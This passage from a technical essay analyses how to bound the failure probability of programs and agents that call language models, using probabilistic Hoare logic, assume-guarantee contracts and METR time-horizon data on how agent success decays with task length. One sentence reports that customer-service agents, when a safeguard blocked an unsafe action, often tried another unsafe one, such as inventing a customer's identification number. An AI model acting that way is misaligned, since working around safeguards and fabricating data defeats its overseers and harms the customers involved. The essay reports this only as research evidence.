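| Sequence | one piece of code, then another | β₁ + β₂ |
| Conjunction | two postconditions of the same code | β₁ + β₂ |
| Cases | two alternatives joined by "or" | the larger of β₁ and β₂ |
| Branch | an "if" and an "else" | one β that covers both branches |
| Loop | at most k passes through the same code | k × β |

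The allowances add when a single run can fail in more than one place. A sequence executes both pieces of code, so either can fail, and the union bound gives the sum of their allowances. Allowances also add when one run must meet two postconditions. A loop is a sequence of up to k copies of the same code. Its proof needs an invariant, a claim that each pass keeps true except with probability β.

The allowances don't add when only one of them applies to any given run. The starting state determines whether an "if" condition is true, so a run takes one branch and can't be affected by failures in the other. The branch rule requires the same β for both branches, but the weakening rule lets us raise the smaller β to match the larger. The case rule covers starting states that meet one precondition or another. It is the per-input version of the disjunction rule, so the larger bound is enough.

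*Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) automates proofs of this kind and illustrates the difference with a program that tosses a fair coin. On heads it gives a wrong answer with probability p, and on tails with probability p/2. If p is 4%, the program fails 3% of the time. Adding the bounds for the two routes gives 6%, and taking the larger gives 4%. These rules don't reach 3% because they don't average over the coin toss.

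The loop rule also requires the loop to stop within k passes. Without this requirement, a program could satisfy any postcondition by running forever, because aHL counts only the final states that violate Ψ, and an endless run has no final state.

### A refund program, line by line

The program below calls a model on lines 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. To try a payment, the model fills in a payment form. The payment service then either pays or reports that it is busy, in which case no money moves.

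```
 1  order ← find_order(message)
 2  if order is made-to-order then
 3      amount ← refund_less_deposit(order)
 4  else
 5      amount ← standard_refund(order)
 6  paid ← try_payment(order, amount)
 7  retries ← 0
 8  while not paid and retries < 3 do
 9      paid ← try_payment(order, amount)
10      retries ← retries + 1
11  if not paid then pass the request to staff
```

Suppose for now that every model call has a bound that holds from every state meeting its precondition. The order finder fails with probability at most 0.03. The model gets the amount wrong with probability at most 0.03 for made-to-order goods and 0.01 for ordinary goods. Each payment attempt sends a wrong refund with probability at most 0.005.

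| Lines | What holds afterwards | Rule | Added to β | Total β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order is right | Bound for the call | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2–5 | The amount is right too | Branch, with 0.01 raised to 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 6 | Either the right refund has gone out or no money has moved | Bound for the call | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 7 | The same | Assignment | 0 | 0.065 |
| 8–10 | The same, and the refund has gone out or three retries have failed | Loop, 3 × 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
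| 11 | The right refund has gone out or staff have the request | Branch without random draws | 0 | 0.08 |

The sequence rule adds up the rows. The claim on line 6 is the loop's invariant. The frame rule extends the claim "the order is right" to the payment lines, because nothing in between changes the order.

So for any refund request, the program pays the right refund or passes the request to staff, except with probability at most 0.08. This matches the assistant's earlier allowances of 0.03 for the order and 0.05 for the refund, with the 0.05 now split into 0.03 for the amount and 0.02 for four payment attempts. aHL's sequence rule adds the failure bounds, as the plain sum for chains does, so its result is slightly higher than the 0.0785 from cut.

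An ordinary program verifier can also keep track of these allowances. Barthe and colleagues add a counter to the program that starts at zero and grows by the allowance of each random draw. The verifier assumes that every draw meets its requirement, and proves that the postcondition holds and the counter never exceeds β. The guarantee therefore depends on the largest total allowance along any route through the code. In the refund program, that total is 0.08, which occurs for made-to-order goods, while the routes for ordinary goods total at most 0.06.

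The loop rule often gives a looser bound than necessary because it counts all three retries in full, even though most runs need none. If the payment service is busy with probability at most 0.1 from any state, the probability that any of the four attempts sends a wrong refund is at most 0.005 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001), or about 0.0056, compared with the 0.02 in the proof.

A program that passed every request to staff would meet the postcondition with β = 0, so the shop needs a separate bound on how often staff get the request. If the service is busy with probability at most 0.1 from every state, all four attempts fail with probability at most 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But aHL can't derive this bound, because its rules never multiply failure probabilities. The assumption is also doubtful, because during an outage the service is busy every time.

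### When a model call replaces a known random draw

Barthe and colleagues apply aHL to algorithms that add random noise to protect people's privacy. One such algorithm adds noise to the score of every option in a set, then picks the option with the highest noisy score. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, so it exceeds t units in size with probability about e⁻ᵗ. For 100 options and a total β of 0.01, each draw has an allowance of 0.0001, which corresponds to a margin of 9.2 units. Except with probability 0.01, the errors in any two scores then total at most 18.4 units, so the chosen option is at most that far below the best. A single draw with an allowance of 0.01 would have a margin of 4.6 units, so making the allowance a hundred times stricter only doubles the margin.

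No such formula exists for a model that reads a customer's message. To use a random draw in a proof, aHL requires a bound that holds in every state meeting the precondition, but tests give averages over inputs. The gift-blind order finder is 97% reliable on average, but it always fails on gift requests, which meet the precondition because they are also refund requests. The smallest valid β for line 1 is therefore 1, so the proof gives no useful bound on the whole program's probability of failure.

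The total of 0.08 can still be correct as a population guarantee. Suppose the shop measures each allowance on the requests that reach its line in the running assistant without an earlier error. At the branch, the failure rate is an average of the rates for the two kinds of goods, so it is at most 0.03. The allowances then add up to 0.08 by the same first-failure argument as for a simple chain.

However, some of aHL's rules don't hold for population guarantees. Weakening also lets us narrow a precondition, so a bound for refund requests becomes a bound for refund requests about gifts. This inference is invalid when the bound is an average, because it relies on plain monotony, which Adams's test rejects. The case rule also fails for averages when situations overlap.

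This matters when developers reuse code. They can call a procedure they have proved correct in aHL wherever its precondition holds, but a tested procedure keeps its guarantee only where inputs occur in the same proportions as in the tests.

### Contracts that include a distribution

One remedy is to write the distribution of inputs into the specification. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) was motivated by aircraft and car manufacturing, where companies buy whole subsystems from suppliers and often discover design errors only when they put the parts together. The paper starts from assume-guarantee contracts, which pair an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. A component satisfies its contract if every run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. When two components work together,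 one component's guarantee can meet part of the other's assumption.

In the probabilistic version, some of the inputs that a component does not control follow a stated probability distribution, and the rest can take any value. A component satisfies the contract at level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it keeps its guarantee whatever the other inputs are. (β is a probability of success here, whereas in aHL it is a probability of failure.) The contract is thus a population guarantee over the random inputs and a worst-case guarantee over the others. For example, the shop could assume that customers' messages follow the tested distribution but allow the payment service to respond in any way.

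Because the distribution is part of the contract, not the component, a customer can state it in advance and ask a supplier for a certain level of reliability. If the furniture shop had done this, its supplier would have had to account for the right proportion of made-to-order goods, and a test made up almost entirely of ordinary goods would not have been enough.

Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, together they satisfy the combined contract at level β₁ × β₂. The definition requires independence. The two components must have separate random inputs whose joint distribution is the product of the two distributions, and neither component may produce a value that the other treats as random.

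That last condition excludes an ordinary chain, where the refund step's input is the order that the finder produces. In Delahaye and Caillaud's workaround, the refund step's contract no longer treats the order as random, and an extra wrapper component passes the order on. But then the refund step must keep its guarantee for every order that meets the assumption, so a test average is again not enough.

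The contract's level can be even harder to reach than a per-input guarantee. Suppose that ten orders are possible, and treat the refund step's own random draws as a random input. For each order, the step fails on 5% of the draws, and no draw fails for more than one order. The step is then 95% reliable on every order, but only half of the draws give the right refund for all ten, so the contract's level is 0.5.

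### Contracts between agents

Agent Behavioral Contracts, the framework of Bhardwaj and colleagues, applies the same idea to language-model agents. The care-home robot's three safety layers have assume-guarantee contracts as well. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' framework, two agents are composable if they meet four conditions:

- **C1, interface compatibility.** The first agent's output is of a type that the second accepts. If the order finder returns an order number, the refund agent must take order numbers.
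- **C2, assumption discharge.** The first agent's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff, implies the second agent's preconditions. If the finder's order belongs to the customer and its number arrives unchanged, the refund agent can rely on having one of the customer's orders.
- **C3, governance consistency.** The first agent's policies allow nothing that the second agent's policies prohibit.
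- **C4, recovery independence.** If the first agent breaks a soft constraint and recovers, its new state still meets the second agent's preconditions.

The deterministic theorem, which covers agents that always keep their contracts, requires the four conditions. C4 does not involve probability, despite its name. Before running anything, developers can check much of what the conditions require, for instance by comparing types and lists of permissions.

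For agents that only usually keep their contracts, the framework adds a fifth condition. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second agents keep their contracts, and let H be the event that the handoff condition holds. Then C5 requires

P(E₂|E₁ and H) = P(E₂|H)

Once the handoff is correct, in other words, the second agent's chance of success must not depend on whether the first agent kept its contract. Under C1 to C5, the pair's reliability is at least

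p₁ × p₂ × p_h

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' reliabilities and p_h is the handoff's. With 0.97 for the order finder, 0.95 for the refund agent and 0.99 for the handoff, the bound is about 0.912.

The chain rule shows exactly what C5 contributes. For any two agents,

P(E₁ and H and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(H|E₁) × P(E₂|E₁ and H)

As with cut, the shop can multiply without assuming independence if it measures the last factor in the running chain. If it has tested the refund agent separately on correct handoffs, C5 lets it use that figure as the last factor. The shop must still measure the handoff's reliability on runs in which the first agent kept its contract. If the handoff tends to fail on different tasks from the first agent, using its overall success rate makes the product slightly too high.

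C5 can fail even when C1 to C4 all hold. If both agents read the same confusing message, it may affect both, and checking types or permissions will not reveal this. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own experiments with two copies of one model contradict C5.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the model does

Developers can avoid estimating a model's reliability if fixed code enforces the requirement. aHL can already express this. Barthe and colleagues use it for programs whose next input may come from an adversary, and their proof assumes nothing about an external procedure except the type of value it returns. If we treat a model call as such a procedure, we can't prove that the refund is right. But if the payment service rejects any refund above the price paid, we can prove with β = 0 that the shop never refunds more than that.

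*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends this approach to agents with many tools. Its theorem combines guarantees for separate modules into one for the whole system, provided that the proof for each tool also covers the modules the tool leaves alone. A separate isolation condition makes the guarantee hold whatever the agent computes or requests. The guarantees need no independence assumption because they don't depend on how often the agent is right.

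A weaker option is to monitor the agent as it works. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's sequence of tool calls and reports whether the contract is idle, active or broken. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Each verdict covers a single session, so the shop would have to count verdicts over many sessions to get a population guarantee.

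Hard limits can make a system safe without ensuring that it completes its tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that tested safeguards on two fairly small open models in simulated customer service. The safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a safeguard blocked an action, the agents often tried another unsafe one, such as inventing a customer's identification number. A guarantee with β = 0 that the refund limit holds therefore has to be combined with a probabilistic guarantee that the refund is correct.

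### Languages for programs that call models

Two programming languages from 2026 treat model calls as a basic part of a program. Neither yet produces a bound like aHL's.

*PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) treats every model call as a random draw. The developer adds statements to the program that score each run, for instance by asking a model whether a plan is correct or by counting warnings in generated code. The software runs the program several times and returns the different answers, each with a weight based on its scores. In one example, a program generated a function for a sequence of numbers. Of five runs, three produced the same wrong formula, one produced a different wrong formula and one produced the right formula. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula, but the right one received a weight of 0.99988.

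That weight doesn't mean the answer is 99.988% likely to be right, because the weights always add up to 1. If all five runs gave the same wrong answer, it would have a weight of 1 even if its scores were poor. Weighting raised one small model's accuracy on basic Python tasks from 69.7% to 80.5%, but it lowered another model's accuracy on harder programming problems from 20.8% to 8.0%, even though at least one of the five runs was right on 40.2% of those problems.

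The approach is safer when the check is reliable. Mandel and colleagues also built an agent that writes mathematical proofs and stops only when the proof checker Rocq accepts one. Rocq will not accept a wrong proof, though the agent can still fail to find a proof. With the same limit on generated text, the agent solved about 73 of 244 problems when it worked on one attempt at a time, and 95 when it ran 40 attempts in parallel and favoured those with fewer errors.

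In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) instead proves properties that do not depend on the quality of the answers. λ_A is a small formal language with model calls, tools, branches, checks and loops with a maximum number of steps. Using the same proof checker, under its older name Coq, Liu proves that any program that passes the language's type checks either returns a result of the expected type or stops at a failed check. A loop with a limit of n steps ends within n steps if each call ends.

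The step limit also bounds the cost. For an agent with at most 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call, Liu gives a maximum of $0.20. That figure excludes tool calls. Liu's test of the bound allows one model call and one tool call per step, which would raise the maximum to $0.40 if each tool call also cost $0.01.

Liu also built a tool that checks agents' configuration files for structural mistakes, such as a loop with no way to finish early. It reported errors in 94.1% of 835 files from GitHub. When Liu checked 50 of these errors by hand, 23 were false alarms, because the missing part was in the accompanying Python code or settings. Analyzing the Python code as well removed 22 of the 23. A proof about a program therefore has to cover the whole program, which for many agents includes more than the configuration file.

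The types in λ_A do not distinguish a right order number from a wrong one, since both are text. Liu's proofs also assume that each model call gives a single fixed answer at temperature zero, and Liu leaves a probabilistic version to future work. Temperature zero does not ensure a fixed answer in practice, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed. λ_A's step limit does provide the number k that aHL's loop rule needs, but applying the rule also requires a bound on each call's probability of failure, which λ_A lacks.

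### Few specifications mention probability

Research on formal guarantees for agents rarely uses probabilities. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026. Thirteen were based on temporal logic, which describes the order of events ("authenticate before reading customer data"), but only one on probability. That study's system, ProbGuard, uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and warns when a violation becomes too likely. In simulated household tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks.

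The true number of probabilistic studies is somewhat higher. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant papers that their review had missed. One describes AgentGuard, which learns a similar model while the agent runs and uses it to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes.

Dantas and colleagues argue that rules that allow no failures do not suit systems that behave randomly. They propose rules such as "the probability of reading data without authentication is less than 0.01". Software for checking such rules against a probabilistic model has long existed, but none of the 38 studies in the review used the standard method to check agents' plans. The review also lists assume-guarantee contracts between agents as an open problem, because established methods do not yet cover components with unpredictable outputs.

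A bound on β also does not cover mistakes in the specification itself. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems from ordinary English into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. If the shop's formal rule leaves out the deposit on made-to-order goods, the assistant can satisfy its postcondition on every request and still refund too much on those goods.

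## Does the success of real agents fall geometrically with the number of steps?

People often argue that agents will fail at long tasks because small error rates compound. By this reasoning, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would get 20 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made the same argument about generated text. If each token is an irreparable error with probability e, a text of T tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^T. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability falls to a half after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a text of 5,000 tokens would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time.

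A success rate falls geometrically when every extra step multiplies it by the same number. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to calculate when a model's success rate drops below half. This happens at step 14 with 95% accuracy per step, step 69 with 99% and step 693 with 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

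By the chain rule, 36% is a valid floor if every step succeeds at least 95% of the time after a correct history. To use 36% as a forecast, we also have to assume that every step has the same failure rate, failures are independent, and the agent never repairs an error. Real agents can break each of these assumptions, with different effects on how success falls with the number of steps.

### A failure rate that changes along the way

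The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given success so far. Suppose three agents each attempt 20 steps, with an average hazard rate of 5% per step. The rate is constant for one agent, higher in the second half for another, and higher in the first half for the third.

| Failure rate per step | Success after 10 steps | Success after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for ten steps, then 9% | 90.4% | 35.2% |
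| 5% throughout | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 9% for ten steps, then 1% | 38.9% | 35.2% |

All three agents end up with nearly the same success rate, but a tester who had seen only ten-step tasks could not know this. Squaring the ten-step results would give twenty-step forecasts of 82%, 36% and 15%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which analyses 10,664 agent runs, similarly reports that a good result at 8 steps was a poor predictor of the result at 32. Success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model.

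### Tasks of different difficulty

Now suppose that the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of the tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 1% per step, and half are hard, with 9%. Failures are then no longer independent across the whole set of tasks, because an agent that has succeeded so far is probably working on an easy one.

Averaged over both kinds, success is 48% after 20 steps and 31% after 50. A constant failure rate of 5% per step would give 36% and 8%. Of the runs that survive 20 steps, 84% are on easy tasks, so the failure rate at the next step is only about 2.3%. The overall hazard rate has more than halved from 5%, although it has stayed constant within each task.

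### An agent that recovers from errors

To drop the last assumption, suppose an agent is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes wrong at the next step with probability 0.05. If it is off track, it recovers at the next step with probability 0.5. Let g be the probability that it is on track now. The probability that it is on track after the next step is

0.95g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5 + 0.45g

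This equals g when g is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. If an agent starts on track, its chance of being on track therefore falls quickly towards 91% and stays there, however long the task is. In general, the long-run chance is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the error and recovery rates.

After 20 steps, the agent has made no errors in 36% of runs, but it is on track in 91% of them. The 36% figure applies if every step has to be right, as when each step sends a payment. The 91% figure applies if only the final result matters, as when an agent edits a program until it passes its tests.

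In most real tasks, an agent can repair some errors but not others. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, so that at each step an agent on track has a 0.5% chance of ruining the task and a 4.5% chance of making an error it can fix.

| Steps | Every step right | On track at the end, all errors reparable | On track at the end, one error in ten permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 91% | 84% |
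| 100 | 0.6% | 91% | 58% |

In the last column, success again falls geometrically, but by about 0.46% per step instead of 5%. Over a long task, the rate of permanent errors therefore matters much more than the overall error rate.

Miranda proposes testing whether a two-state model of this kind predicts success better than (1 − e)^T when a checker can alert the AI model to an invalid step. There is already evidence that agents recover from mistakes. The model trained to navigate to a target viewpoint succeeded far more often than the product of its step accuracies implied. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, compared transcripts of failed runs. Newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

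### Models that see their own errors

Experiments on real tasks can't easily separate these effects, because long tasks differ from short ones in many ways. Sinha and colleagues therefore made a task whose steps are all alike. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't need to make a plan or use outside knowledge.

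Models with at least eight billion parameters were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

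To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history the model saw, inserting wrong totals at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were affected too, although with an error-free history they were still almost perfect at turn 100.

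Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption, but it cannot lower the probability that every step is right, because that probability depends only on how the model behaves after a correct history. The largest models' accuracy after a correct history hardly changed over 100 turns, which is consistent with a geometric decline in the share of error-free runs. The smaller models became less accurate even after a correct history, so their share of error-free runs must fall faster than geometrically.

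Self-conditioning makes recovery harder. If the recovery rate in the two-state model fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of time the agent is on track in the long run would fall from 91% to 67%.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show this effect. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the prompt helped models that do not reason this way, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

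Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single response. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 (2025) handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors followed the geometric law, it would have made about one error every 9,750 steps. LeCun's formula may therefore be right for a given e without ruling out accurate long texts, because e can be extremely small.

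### Half-lives and time horizons

The largest body of evidence on real tasks comes from METR. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

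A horizon gives the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but not its success rate at other lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

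Ord judged that this law, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted the results on METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. The law implies that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was 15 minutes, or a quarter of its horizon, and the difference was within the margin of error. This is the best evidence for a geometric law in real tasks.

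Other figures in the same data fit a constant hazard less well. Across METR's models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 3.1 times shorter. Human results deviated much more. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

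Long tasks may also be harder rather than just longer. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt like a game between the agent and the task, with the task's duration as a measure of its strength. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

h/(h + t)

This gives an 80% success rate at exactly a quarter of the horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. At twice the horizon it gives 33%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. At ten times the horizon it gives 9%, compared with 0.1%. The two explanations therefore give similar results near the horizon, where METR has most of its information, but very different results for much longer tasks.

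Recent figures from real work also show a slower decline than the half-life law predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the half-life law, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. In March the agents completed 23% and 13%, while the law would put the second figure at 5%. But the longer tasks may have been different in kind. In October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so even a small difference in the mix of tasks could affect the comparison.

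### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the half-life hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the geometric law in which the probability of success is

exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The value of k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

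That conclusion does not follow from the curve, because METR runs each task at only one length and the curve compares different tasks. As with the easy and hard tasks above, the overall failure rate can fall even if it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of such constant-rate tasks can produce either METR's usual type of curve or the Weibull curve, whenever the curve is no steeper than a certain limit. Tasks in which the failure rate rises can also produce these curves. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate within each task, on tasks of mixed difficulty, the fitted k was 0.532, even lower than the value for real agents.

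Running the same task several times can provide the missing information. If an agent has a constant hazard on each task, two runs of a one-hour task expose it to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so succeeding on both short runs should be as likely as succeeding on the long one. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than a repeat of the first hour, so two short successes are more likely than one long success. If the hazard falls, they are less likely. The comparison still holds when tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, because both short runs face the same task.

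Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, the basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

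These results also assume that repeated runs on a given task are independent, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are instead harder from the start, the calculation could show a rising hazard even if agents don't get worse as they work. Zhao suggests settling this by testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole task.

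### Decay that depends on the kind of work

The time a task takes a person is a rough substitute for the number of steps it takes an agent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. They gave ten models with downloadable weights 396 tasks, spread evenly over three kinds of work and four ranges of duration. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total.

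No single rate of decline per minute could describe all three kinds of task. From tasks of up to five minutes to tasks of two hours or more, the average score, which gave credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the short ones, so the geometric prediction for these tasks is the short-task success rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction is 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. The same calculation for all ten models gives a different overall result.

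| Model | Success on short tasks | Geometric prediction for long tasks | Actual success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
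| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the geometric prediction, though some only slightly. Six of the ten did better on tasks of two hours or more than on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, which is inconsistent with a steady decline in success as tasks get longer. The tasks in the longest range may have been easier for an agent than their duration suggests.

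The paper's other evidence for accumulating errors is that, in longer runs, agents more often failed before finishing the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones. But an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate errors, so the increase fits better with long tasks being harder from the beginning.

### Why a fitted curve is not a guarantee

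Many users need a success rate of 99%, and the task length at which a model achieves it depends heavily on the choice of curve. If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a constant hazard, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. If it follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the limit is 84 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other.

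More data of the same kind would not easily resolve this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also change the result. If mistakes in the instructions make 1% of tasks impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

The task lengths are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons using people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed in any of these checks, so the trend is much more certain than the horizons themselves.

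Even an accurate curve describes an average over the tasks used to produce it, so it may not apply to a different set of tasks, such as a shop's refund requests. The agent's set-up also matters, since models that reason before answering avoided the self-conditioning that affected other models.

The product of minimum success rates is more pessimistic than most of these curves, but it can serve as a guarantee. If the shop wants to promise that 90% of 20-step requests will succeed, it can either show that every step succeeds at least 99.5% of the time after a correct history or test the agent on enough 20-step requests. Fitting a curve to its results on five-step requests would not guarantee that success rate.

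## Do repeated attempts and checkers make a chain more reliable?

If each of the 20 steps in a chain succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all 20 succeed about 36% of the time. If developers run each step three times and keep the answer that at least two runs agree on, each step succeeds with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%, and all 20 succeed about 86% of the time. The gain is much smaller if the three runs tend to fail on the same requests.

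A step that is run several times is a redundant system, because it can succeed even if some of the runs fail. Dependence between failures has opposite effects on redundant and series systems.

### Gains from independent attempts

Retries help when the program can detect that an attempt has failed, for example because a file doesn't open or a test doesn't pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.9, that is 10% for one attempt, 1% for two and 0.1% for three.

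A majority vote doesn't require the program to recognise failure. At p = 0.9, a majority of three votes is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a general bound for an odd number n of independent votes. If p is above ½, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

Voting lowers reliability when each vote is right less than half the time. If each vote is right 40% of the time and all the wrong votes give the same answer, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right only 25% of the time.

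### Why attempts fail together

Take two copies of a step that each fail 10% of the time, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Both fail with probability

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The chance that both copies fail is 1% if their failures are independent and 9.1% if the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.9. In the second case, the backup succeeds fewer than one in ten times when the first copy fails.

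Such a correlation arises whenever some requests are harder than others, even if the copies have no contact with each other. Suppose that 100 of 1,100 refund requests concern gifts, and that the order finder always fails on those and fails 1% of the time on each of the other 1,000. It then fails on 110 requests on average, or 10%. Two attempts at the same request are independent once we know which request it is. But a failed first attempt is strong evidence that the request concerns a gift, in which case the second attempt will fail too. Both attempts fail on 100.1 requests on average, or 9.1%.

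In general, let r(x) be the probability of success on request x, as before, and let p be its average. The correlation between two attempts is

ρ = Var(r)/(p(1 − p))

where Var(r) is the variance of r(x) across requests. It is 0 if every request has the same chance of success and 1 if each request either always succeeds or always fails. For the 1,100 requests it is exactly 0.9.

| | If attempts were independent | On the 1,100 requests |
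|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of two is right | 99% | 90.9% |
| At least one of ten is right | over 99.99% | 90.9% |
| A majority of three is right | 97.2% | 90.9% |
| All of five are right | 59.0% | 86.5% |

Repetition removes nearly all of the ten random failures but none of the 100 systematic ones. Aksu proves that, with enough votes, the majority is right on exactly those requests where a single vote is more likely to be right than wrong, ignoring exact ties.

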